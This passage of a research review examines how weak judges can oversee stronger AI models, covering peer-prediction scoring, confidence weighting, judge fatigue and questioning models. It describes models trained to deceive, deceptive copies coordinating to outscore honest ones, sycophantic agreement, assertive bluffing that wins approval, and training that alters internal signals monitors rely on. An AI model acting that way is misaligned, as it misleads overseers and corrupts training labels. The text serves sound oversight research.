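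Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to choose answers instead of rewarding people. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions that included general knowledge and medical diagnoses.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to train a language model not to give in to users who insist on a wrong view. The model stood in for a group of people by answering the same true-or-false question several times, each time also predicting what the other answers would be. After training, the share of answers it changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The reward did not use the correct answers, so it could only encourage the model to say what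 it already believed.

### A weak expert as the forecaster

Written answers are harder to forecast than ratings because there are so many possible ones. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give this job to a small language model, which they call the expert. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer, the target, first without and then with another model's answer, the source, in front of it. The source's score is

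log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where both probabilities come from the expert. The researchers first show it a few other questions with both models' answers, so that it can learn how the answers are related. They then add up the scores over all pairs of models, and over all experts if there are several.

Suppose the question is whether a clause in a contract is enforceable, and the expert has no knowledge of contract law. It first gives the target's answer a probability of 20%. After reading an honest answer from the source, it raises this to 50%, so the source scores ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. A made-up answer might instead lower the probability to 10% and score −0.69. The expert only has to judge how the source's answer changes the probability of the target's answer, not whether the clause is enforceable.

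Building on work by Schoenebeck and Yu, Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers from the models and honest probabilities from the experts form an equilibrium if they all share a prior. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. This is because, when the experts' probabilities are correct, a model's expected score measures how much information its answer contains about the other models' answers. Lying or leaving something out can't add information, so it can't raise the expected score.

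The shared prior is a strong assumption because the expert must know exactly how likely each combination of answers is. Under a second theorem, beliefs can differ and honest answers are still close to an equilibrium, as long as there are many models and experts, they come from the same population, and their disagreements are not too large. But a tiny expert and the much larger models it scores are hardly random draws from one population, so neither theorem shows whether the method works for them.

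Bergemann and colleagues assume that the developer knows what each type of model believes about the others, and that no two types have the same beliefs. The developer can then increase the peer scores until they outweigh any benefit from lying. Combined with rewards for following instructions, these scores can secure any behaviour that the models are capable of. Qiu and colleagues' expert has to estimate the relationships that Bergemann and colleagues assume the developer knows.

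### Experiments with a very small expert

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had told to deceive. An expert model with 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair.

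The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. It regained less when the small expert or a 7-billion-parameter judge simply rated the answers.

The original model could already give the answers that the deceptive training had suppressed, and three of the four copies were answering honestly. The same training barely changed an undamaged model. A very weak expert thus restored honesty, but the experiment provides no evidence that it could help a model become more accurate than it had been before.

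In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones as the size gap between expert and model changed. The experts had between 0.135 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the models they scored had 2, 8 or 27 billion. Ordinary judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the gap grew, including when the model was more than 100 times the size of the expert.

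Qiu and colleagues explain this result by comparing the expert to a juror. A knowledgeable juror can work out most of what a defendant will say without help, so an informant's testimony makes little difference. A juror who knows less has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps more, false testimony does more harm, and the gap between their scores widens.

The detailed results are less consistent. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest version of a model the higher score on 54% of questions when the model was the same size as the expert, and on 80% when the model had 3 billion parameters. But an expert with 3 billion parameters favored the honest version of a related 7-billion-parameter model on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance. Experts of similar size could also give very different results. A developer would therefore need to test candidate experts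 on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues also recommend.

A high score is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct than that it is honest. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary judge of the same size reached 0.24. The negative correlation means the larger expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low when one of the two measures has only two values, right or wrong, but this can't explain the negative sign.

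### When dishonest answers score as well

A mechanism with an honest equilibrium can also have equilibria in which nobody is honest. In Miller and colleagues' example, suppose all buyers report a pleasant experience whatever happened. The forecast always gives that report a 71% chance, so everyone scores ln(0.71), or −0.34, which is higher than the average of about −0.63 that honest buyers would get. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), the original form of peer prediction often has dishonest equilibria with higher payments than the honest one. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, in some settings, a designer can choose the payments so that they are higher in the honest equilibrium than in any other.

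The score that Qiu and colleagues use removes most of the incentive to give an empty answer. If every model gives the same answer to every question, the expert can predict it without reading any other model's answer, so every score is zero. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves a similar result for a different mechanism. Identical empty answers are still an equilibrium there, but they earn zero, which is less than honest answers earn.

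Swapping the meaning of answers is harder to deter. If every model says "safe" when it believes a program is unsafe, and vice versa, each answer is as informative about the others as before, so an expert that has adjusted to the swap gives the same scores. *Equilibrium Selection* proves that a large class of mechanisms designed without knowledge of the prior can't give honesty a higher score than every such swap.

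Training seems unlikely to produce this particular swap, because models start out using words with their usual meanings and the first to switch would lose points. A few questions with known answers would also expose it, as in Li and Cai's two-world example.

A group of deceptive models is a more practical worry. Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four models were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher than the deceptive ones when only one was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert was more robust, though its results were mixed when three were deceptive. Even then, a deceptive model would on average have gained by becoming honest while the others stayed the same. This matters if developers use this method to reward several copies of the same model, because whatever makes one copy deceptive may affect them all,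 and the theorems cover only a model that changes its strategy alone.

A false answer can also score well without any deception if models share the same mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists could have honestly told each other that light travels through the aether, and each answer would have helped predict the next. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that this overlap was greater for more accurate models.

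Qiu and colleagues argue that a model that knows better than its peers can still score well when its answer differs from theirs, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This works if the expert can use the correct answer to predict the others' mistakes. A weak expert may notice only that the answers differ and give the better-informed model a low score.

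The results by subject are consistent with this concern. The correlation between a model's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, where a model can often work out the answer, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics, which would weaken the method there. Shared misconceptions could produce the same pattern, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

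## A judge's confidence, time and attention

A developer who wants to give guesses less weight has to know which verdicts are guesses, and often only the judge knows. UK AISI therefore lists weighting verdicts by the judge's stated confidence among its open questions. Whether this works depends on the judges' metacognition, their knowledge of their own thinking.

Metacognition involves two separate abilities. Calibration is how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Discrimination is being more confident in one's right answers than in one's wrong ones. Suppose Carla and Hugo each compare 100 pairs of programs and pick the better program in 70 of them.

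| Judge | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 70% | 100 | 70 | 11.9 bits |
| Hugo, when sure | 90% | 50 | 45 | 26.6 bits |
| Hugo, when unsure | 50% | 50 | 25 | 0 bits |

One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A verdict that is right with probability p carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Both judges are perfectly calibrated, but only Hugo's confidence helps find mistakes. Without it, his verdicts would provide 11.9 bits of information, the same as Carla's. If he said 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 50%, he would be badly calibrated, but a developer could correct that by testing him on questions with known answers. No such correction would show which 30 of Carla's verdicts are wrong.

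### Seeing a fault and being ready to reject

When judges approve or reject single outputs, their errors also depend on how readily they approve. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, separates this readiness from the ability to see faults. It assumes that each output gives the judge an impression of how faulty it is, and that the judge rejects the output if the impression is stronger than a threshold, called the criterion. Let H be the share of faulty outputs the judge rejects and F the share of good outputs the judge rejects. Then

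sensitivity (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher criterion means the judge approves more readily.

A judge who rejects 84% of faulty outputs and 16% of good ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. A judge who rejects 50% of faulty outputs and 2.3% of good ones has the same sensitivity but a criterion of 1. If half the outputs are faulty, the first judge is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. If only 1% are faulty, the first is still right 84% of the time, but the second is right 97% of the time. The two judges are equally good at detecting faults, but which one is more accurate depends on how many outputs are faulty, so accuracy alone is not a measure of that ability.

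### Three ways to use confidence

Let s be the judge's stated confidence in a choice and p the probability the reward model gives to that choice. A developer can use s in three ways:

- drop the label if s is below some cut-off
- weight the label, so that its loss is −w log p, with w larger when s is larger
- make it a soft label, with the loss −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

A weighted label always pushes p towards 1, but less strongly when the judge is unsure, whereas a soft label pushes p towards s. The difference matters most when the judge's confidence is 50%. A soft label then trains the reward model to rate the two programs as equally good, while a label with zero weight has no effect. A judge who can't follow the code may say 50% about programs of very different quality, so soft labels are better suited to judges who think the programs are close in quality than to judges who can't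 tell which is better.

Suppose a judge reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. A soft label of 90% trains the reward model to score the chosen output ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, above the other, when the judge's accuracy justifies a lead of only 0.4. If the weight is 2s − 1, the label gets a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2.

A judge who overstates their confidence does less harm if they do so equally on every program, because the labels they are surest of still get the most weight. It is worse if a judge who reports 90% confidence is right about that often on simple programs but much less often on difficult ones. Training then relies too much on the labels most likely to be wrong.

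A developer can correct a judge's stated confidence by replacing each level with the share of the judge's verdicts at that level that were right on questions with known answers. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) instead uses how often each annotator agreed with others at each confidence level, which requires no known answers. Agreement is a misleading measure if the annotators make the same mistake.

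### Experiments with confidence-weighted labels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests of people's own stated confidence. The researchers took 41,844 verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers, dropped the 1,712 that annotators had marked "not confident" or "random guess", and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rest using DPO. On a benchmark of difficult requests, the model's win rate against a reference model was 45.2%, compared with 43.7% without the filter. On a second benchmark, the win rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7% with the filter, but after a correction for answer length it rose from 35.6% to 36.1%.

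The filter removed only 4% of the verdicts, because annotators had marked 69% "absolutely confident" and another 27% "fairly confident". Yet Huang and colleagues estimated each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and the average was only about 0.65. Some of the disagreement may reflect taste, but the low average suggests that the annotators doubted themselves too rarely for the filter to help much.

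Weighting looks more promising when a model supplies the confidence. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small models on 30% of a set of human preferences and had them label the rest. They used the difference between a small model's scores for two answers as its confidence. They then trained larger models on these labels and measured how often a separate reward model preferred a larger model's answers to those it gave before preference training. This rate averaged 72.3% when they weighted every label by confidence, compared with 68.5% when they kept only the most confident 30% of labels and 67.5% when they kept 40%. In most comparisons, the weighted labels also did better than a full set of human labels. Each result comes from a single run, and a reward model's preference doesn't show that the answers were more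 often correct.

Many datasets record how much better one answer is than another. This differs from confidence, because a judge can be certain that an answer is only slightly better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), weighting comparisons by preference strength raised a reward model's benchmark score from 91.5 to 92.7. The best way to use preference strength is unclear. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, soft labels based on it did worse than weighting or requiring a minimum lead in score with two starting models, but better than both with a third.

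Soft labels have clearer benefits when people can see what they are judging. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people whether images showed each of the ten digits, and let them answer "unsure". On images that people disagreed about, one small network was right 73.7% of the time after training on soft labels and 69.8% after training on the majority's choice. The researchers consider the networks' better calibration more important than the gain in accuracy.

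*Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) reports a simulation in which soft labels with random errors did better than error-free yes-or-no labels in small samples, but worse once there were more than about 50 examples. Judges of a stronger model can't supply error-free labels of either kind, so soft labels may compare more favourably in their case.

Weighting also changes how much a model gains from misleading its judge. With the weight 2s − 1, a mistake that leaves the judge 95% sure counts 4.5 times as much as one that leaves the judge 60% sure. Training would therefore favour the more convincing mistake, but none of these experiments tested whether this happens.

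### Confidence outside one's expertise

People's confidence in their judgements is informative. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared human and AI judgements of which stories were most alike. When the AI judge was most confident, it agreed with people's most confident judgements 97% of the time and their least confident ones 67% of the time. The sample was small, and agreement doesn't prove that the shared judgement was right.

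People's average confidence can also be close to their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and estimated 70%. They said about 35% of their answers were no better than a coin toss. The more certain they felt, the more overconfident they were.

Harder questions make overconfidence worse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this hard-easy effect in AI models and notes that earlier research found it in people. Signal detection theory offers one possible reason. Suppose good and faulty outputs are equally common, and an output gives an impression one standard deviation to the faulty side of the midpoint between the average impressions of the two kinds. If the judge's sensitivity is 2, the output is faulty with probability 88%. If the sensitivity is 0.2, the probability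 is only 55%. A programmer who moves from familiar to unfamiliar code and still trusts impressions of the same strength just as much will be far too confident. The programmer's discrimination will also get worse, because strong impressions will accompany wrong verdicts almost as often as right ones.

A related claim is that the least skilled people are especially unaware of their limits. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed they were around the 62nd. In 2002, Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller replied that regression to the mean and people's general tendency to think they are above average could produce this pattern. For example, if everyone guessed the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 47 points and the top quarter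 would underrate themselves by about 27. The bottom quarter would then look much less self-aware, even though nobody in either group could judge their own skill.

Both sides accept that the lowest scorers overrate themselves, so a developer shouldn't rely on a weak judge's stated confidence as it stands. The remedy depends on which side is right. If weak judges are just optimistic, rescaling their confidence will help, but if they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, their confidence contains no signal for rescaling to recover.

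How a developer asks judges about their confidence may matter too. Pavlovic and colleagues cite research in which people showed little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they had to give numerical ranges. Partly for this reason, they chose a simple "unsure" option. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* cites evidence that people become less overconfident when someone asks them to consider what information they lack.

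### Paying for honest confidence

A scoring rule sets a judge's pay according to their stated confidence and whether their verdict was right. The rule is proper if judges expect to earn the most by stating their actual confidence. Paying £s for a right verdict and £(1 − s) for a wrong one, where s is the stated confidence, isn't proper. A judge who is 60% sure would expect £0.52 for saying 60% and £0.60 for saying 100%.

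The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is proper. It uses the same squared deduction as the coding model's reward in an earlier section. A judge who states confidence s starts with £1 and loses £(1 − s)² if right and £s² if wrong. A judge who is right 60% of the time loses £0.24 on average by saying 60% and £0.33 by saying 90%. The rule also rewards discrimination, since Carla would lose £0.21 per verdict and Hugo £0.17.

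A proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting, but it doesn't make an honest judge well calibrated. A judge who feels 90% sure but is right less often will still report 90%, and will improve only by learning from the results to be less confident. The developer also needs known answers to calculate the payments. It can mix in unmarked questions whose answers it knows, but a judge who is well calibrated on those may not be on harder ones.

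### How long to spend on a judgement

Suppose a developer can buy 100 minutes of judging. One-minute labels are 65% accurate and five-minute labels are 80% accurate. The formula for Carla and Hugo gives about 6.6 bits in total for 100 one-minute labels and about 5.6 for 20 five-minute labels, so the one-minute labels are the better choice if the errors are independent.

The errors in quick labels often won't be independent. A judge with five minutes per pair can run both programs, but one with only a minute may just pick the tidier program. Tidier programs work a little more often, so that judge may be right 65% of the time. The quick labels then share a blind spot like Ben's, and buying more of them won't help.

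Even a slight overlap in errors can reverse the ranking. When labels bear on the same question, such as which of two coding styles works better, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, n labels are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at just 0.01, the 100 quick labels are worth about 50, or 3.3 bits. If the slow labels have the same correlation, they still carry 4.7 bits, because there are fewer of them to repeat the same mistake.

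Spending the same amount of time on every output also wastes some of a judge's time. Suppose four more minutes would raise a judge's accuracy from 95% to 97% on an easy program, from 60% to 85% on a harder one, and from 50% to 52% on an incomprehensible one. The judge should spend those minutes on the second program. UK AISI notes that people should make both very easy and very hard choices quickly, and asks whether people judging AI output do this.

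The research behind that point used rats. Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, trained 26 rats to tell two kinds of object apart on a screen, with water as the reward for a correct choice. For a rat that is still guessing, their model gives

reward per second = ½ / (T + D)

learning speed ∝ T / (T + D)

where T is the time spent deciding and D is the rest of each trial. If D is 4 seconds, deciding for 4 seconds instead of 1 cuts the reward rate by more than a third but makes learning 2.5 times as fast.

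The rats answered slowly at first and sped up as they improved. They earned less reward early on but learned faster because of it. In a second experiment, rats that had to answer more slowly than usual learned new images faster than rats that had to answer more quickly. When the images were fully or nearly transparent, leaving almost nothing to learn, the rats soon answered faster than before.

The rats found out after every choice whether they were right, but judges of a stronger model usually can't. Slow practice therefore makes sense while judges train on known answers, but it helps less afterwards. A rat that guesses quickly still gets water half the time, whereas a judge who guesses adds a random label to the training data, so judges need a way to skip an output quickly when more time wouldn't help.

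Evidence from people rating AI output is limited. Wen and colleagues gave all their programming judges the same time limit, so their results don't show whether more time would have prevented mistakes.

Developers could also use the time a judge takes to estimate how strong the judge's preference is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add information about this, mainly when the preference is strong, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to more complex reward models. But a judge who doesn't understand two programs well enough to compare them may choose quickly because one is tidier, or because they have given up.

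### Tired judges and rare faults

Attention fades during long tasks. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Showing judges outputs in random order keeps tiredness from affecting one kind of output more than others just because it came last, but it won't help if tired judges regularly prefer, say, the shorter answer.

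Judges also miss faults because faults are rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. UK AISI expects a similar problem for people who audit AI systems, since nearly everything they see will be fine.

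Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's sensitivity (how well they could see the targets) did not reliably change, but their criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting one) rose by 1.80 standard deviations. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. The true rise may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects.

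The shift makes sense for a judge who wants to be right as often as possible. If 1% of outputs are faulty, approving everything gives 99% accuracy. When faults are this rare, a developer who pays judges for accuracy gives them an incentive to approve by default and miss the faults.

Telling people after every item whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. But judges also need feedback to improve their calibration. Summaries after each block of items might be a compromise, since they had no reliable effect on the criterion, but that evidence comes from a single publication. Without feedback, people can make the opposite error. In some classification tasks, people who saw fewer examples of a category began to include things they would previously have left out.

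The known remedies mostly make people readier to report a fault. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven, including slowing responses and having people work in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and feedback into a long search without feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when these earned a larger reward than common ones, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

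Planting known faults among the real items is easier to arrange, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit, whereas *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with screening every image twice. For AI output, planted faults would also let a developer measure how many a judge misses. But the developer can plant only faults that someone already knows how to recognise, and a judge who catches all of those may still miss the ones a stronger model makes.

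## Judging an expert by its manner and by questioning it

A judge who can't find the faults in an output may still be able to tell whether its source deserves trust. People do this whenever they choose between two doctors or two mechanics. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can rationally choose between experts who disagree, and considered five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
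- agreement from other experts
- credentials and ratings
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Some of this evidence loses its value when the expert is a model that developers have trained on the judge's approval.

### Which evidence survives training

Novices struggle to judge experts by their arguments because many expert statements are esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. A shop assistant who reads that a precedent makes a contract clause void can't check what the precedent says or whether it applies. Goldman therefore suggests using arguments indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts any in return, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also indicate knowledge, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without it. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott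 Brewer, who considers an expert's manner especially untrustworthy where people will pay for it. Training on approval creates the same problem because it rewards any manner that judges like.

Agreement from a second expert adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a novice thinks the first expert's claim is 80% likely to be true. If the second expert would endorse it 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the endorsement leaves the probability at 80%. If the second expert would endorse it 90% of the time if it was true and 60% if it was false, the endorsement raises the probability to 86%. A second copy of the same model may be closer to the first case, since it is likely to share the first copy's mistakes.

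Credentials depend on the judgement of whoever awarded them. A model's nearest equivalent is a test score. The score is good evidence if the test has known answers, because a model can't pass a test beyond its ability. If people graded the test without knowing the answers, the score is only another measure of their approval.

Evidence of bias is useful when only one expert has a reason to mislead. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A model trained on approval has the same incentive to please in every answer, so the incentive is a reason for general caution but doesn't show which answers to reject.

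Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice who watches someone get many such predictions right can conclude that the person has real expertise. This evidence holds up best under training because the results don't depend on the judge's opinion. However, the record has to count results, not past approvals, and it may come from tasks easier than the one at hand. Each training update also changes the model, so part of its record belongs to an earlier version. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, casts doubt on whether novices can solve the problem.

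### When a cue is informative

Raters of AI output often have none of this evidence and must rely on cues, easily visible features that people take as signs of quality. UK AISI notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from cues such as tone, confidence and crispness.

A cue is informative only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and it sounds assured in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An assured answer is then right with probability

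(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 75%

and a hesitant one with probability 33%. If training makes the model sound assured in 95% of all its answers, right or wrong, an assured answer is right only 60% of the time. A judge who still relies on the old pattern will trust it too much.

A cue stays informative under pressure if whoever gives it loses more by attaching it to a wrong answer than to a right one. Suppose a builder can earn an extra £1,000 by offering a ten-year guarantee. The builder expects to spend £200 on repairs if the work is good and £3,000 if it is bad. Only a builder whose work is good gains from offering the guarantee, so customers can rely on it. In general, the benefit of giving the cue has to be greater than the loss when the answer is right and smaller than the loss when it is wrong.

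A human expert who bluffs may also face embarrassment or a damaged reputation later. Training on approval removes this deterrent. If judges prefer an assured tone and can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the tone earns the same extra reward either way, so training makes it more common in both right and wrong answers. A developer could restore the deterrent by penalising assured mistakes on questions with known answers. This would make the tone informative on questions that nobody can check only if the model showed the same restraint there.

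### Assurance, length and agreement in people's ratings

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how tone affects raters. They told language models, now long outdated, to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either a cautious or an authoritative tone. One group of people rated the quality of the texts, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

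People missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers. The correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68, but this doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better answers may have sounded more assertive. Llama 2, which had been trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that training on human feedback increases assertiveness, but comparing different models can't isolate the cause.

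Length is also a misleading cue because longer answers usually contain more claims that could be wrong, and the cautious answers in that experiment tended to be shorter. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 82% of the time, and one with 40 claims only 45% of the time. A judge who takes length as a sign of thoroughness may therefore favour the answer with more mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research in which an answer's length and position influenced AI judges' choices.

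Flattery can take the form of agreeing with the judge. Suppose a judge tells the model that they are 70% sure a program is safe. The model answers "safe" 95% of the time when the program is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't. If the model answers "safe", the judge's confidence should rise only to 79%. If it answers "unsafe", the judge's confidence should fall to 23%, because the model rarely contradicts a judge who is right. If training makes the model agree every time, its answer gives the judge no information. Models do give in to pressure in practice, as Mytsyk and colleagues' model did before they trained it to resist.

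A model can also make people less careful by appearing to understand them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one good answer and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a budget. Participants could find these errors by comparing the answers with the written instructions.

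People whose chatbot had asked questions were more satisfied and spent less time checking. They wrote fewer follow-up requests and more often accepted answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept an error if it concerned a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about. Their general trust in the chatbot was no higher, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect. However, the answers in this group followed the preferences people had just given, so people may have accepted more of them partly because they fitted better. The participants were users making choices rather than raters producing training data, but a rater who feels understood could become less careful in the same way.

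### Cues inside the model

If training makes visible cues uninformative, a developer could look for cues that are harder for a model to change. UK AISI asks whether AI models give off signals comparable to a human expert's tone, and whether interpretability tools could find them. These tools analyse a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

Activations can contain such information, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter for weak labels and one of the methods in Anthropic's experiment with AI researchers both relied on it. Neither experiment tested whether the information remains when a model benefits from appearing right.

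The main objection is that training can change activations as well as words. If the reward depends on an internal signal, training reinforces any change that improves the signal, whether or not the answer improves. A developer can avoid this by keeping the signal out of the reward and using it only to check the finished model. Even then, training on approval may change how the model represents a mistake, so the developer would have to retest the signal on questions with known answers after each round of training.

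An internal signal might still be harder to change than a tone of voice. A model may need to track whether a program works to write working programs, and training that destroyed this information would make the model worse at its task. But training could preserve the information and still change the particular signal that the developer has learned to read.

### Asking good questions

A judge can also question the model. In consultancy, a judge questions one model that argues for an assigned answer, and in experiments that answer is often wrong half the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the judges' errors in human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. (Judges have also tended to be less accurate in consultancy than in debate, which a later section covers.)

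The value of a question depends on how much its answer is expected to reduce the judge's uncertainty. If a judge thinks a claim is true with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information gain of a question is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after the answer.

Suppose a program is meant to sort numbers, and a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that it works and a 50% chance that it drops repeated numbers. The judge's uncertainty is 1 bit. The judge could ask what the program returns for the list 3, 1, 3. A working program returns 1, 3, 3 and the faulty one returns 1, 3, so a true answer removes the full bit of uncertainty. Asking about the list 3, 1, 2 removes none, because both versions return 1, 2, 3.

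If the model were perfectly honest and knowledgeable, the judge could also gain 1 bit by just asking whether the program works. The specific question is more useful when the judge can't rely on the model's honesty, because the judge can check the answer by running the program on that list.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions when the answerer makes random mistakes. If the true answer is "yes" with probability p, and the answerer gives the wrong answer with probability ε, then

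expected gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

When p is one half, the gain is 1 bit if no answers are wrong, 0.53 bits if 10% are wrong, and zero if half are wrong. The gain could be lower with a model that has learned to win approval, because its mistakes wouldn't be random. It might say that the program returns 1, 3, 3 in either case. Even a well-chosen question would then yield no gain unless the judge checked the answer.

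People are better at recognising good questions than at thinking of them. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, used a version of Battleship with three ships hidden on a 36-square grid. Forty people saw 18 partly revealed boards and wrote one question about each. They could ask almost anything that had a short answer, such as how long the red ship was. The researchers calculated the expected information gain of 605 questions by comparing the possible answers across all the boards consistent with the revealed squares.

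Only 3% of the questions were useless, but people rarely asked the best ones. The average correlation between how often people asked a question and its information gain was just 0.16. When another 45 people ranked six ready-made questions for each board, their rankings correlated with information gain at 0.89. The correlation was 0.87 in a third experiment, in which people received the answer to their chosen question and could earn money by using it.

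A developer could therefore give judges a list of questions to choose from. But the ranking task may have been unusually easy, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that differed widely in quality and popularity. On one board where the questions were all of similar quality, people's rankings had almost no correlation with information gain. The strong model shouldn't write the list, because it might leave out the questions that would expose its mistakes.

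Battleship differs from supervision in two further ways. The design of Rothe and colleagues' game implied that answers would always be honest, and the rules defined every possible board. A person judging legal advice may not know the ways it could be wrong, and then they can't work out which question would tell those possibilities apart.

Grand and colleagues made the game more realistic by having 42 people play in pairs, with one answering the other's yes-or-no questions. The answers were right 92.5% of the time. People asked useful questions but not the most informative ones, and GPT-5 played about as well as they did. Two weaker models barely improved at hitting ships when a program chose better questions for them, apparently because they couldn't make good use of the answers. A judge who doesn't understand what an expert's answers imply would likewise gain little from asking better questions.

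### Questioning as a series of checks

Zhang and colleagues model a person questioning a language model as an interactive proof, a procedure from theoretical computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can't reproduce the prover's work but can test parts of it, often chosen at random.

In the main example, a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition the schedule must meet for this to be true, such as Lee's two sessions not overlapping, then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If one of 100 conditions is broken, a correctly performed check has a 1% chance of exposing it, whatever answer the model gives.

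The question is a check because it has this known chance of exposing a false claim. A check meets one condition for a good cue, since a false claim is more likely to fail it than a true one. Asking the model to explain its schedule may help the organiser decide where to look, but a convincing explanation doesn't count as evidence.

The method needs a bound on each of two kinds of error:

- q is the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim
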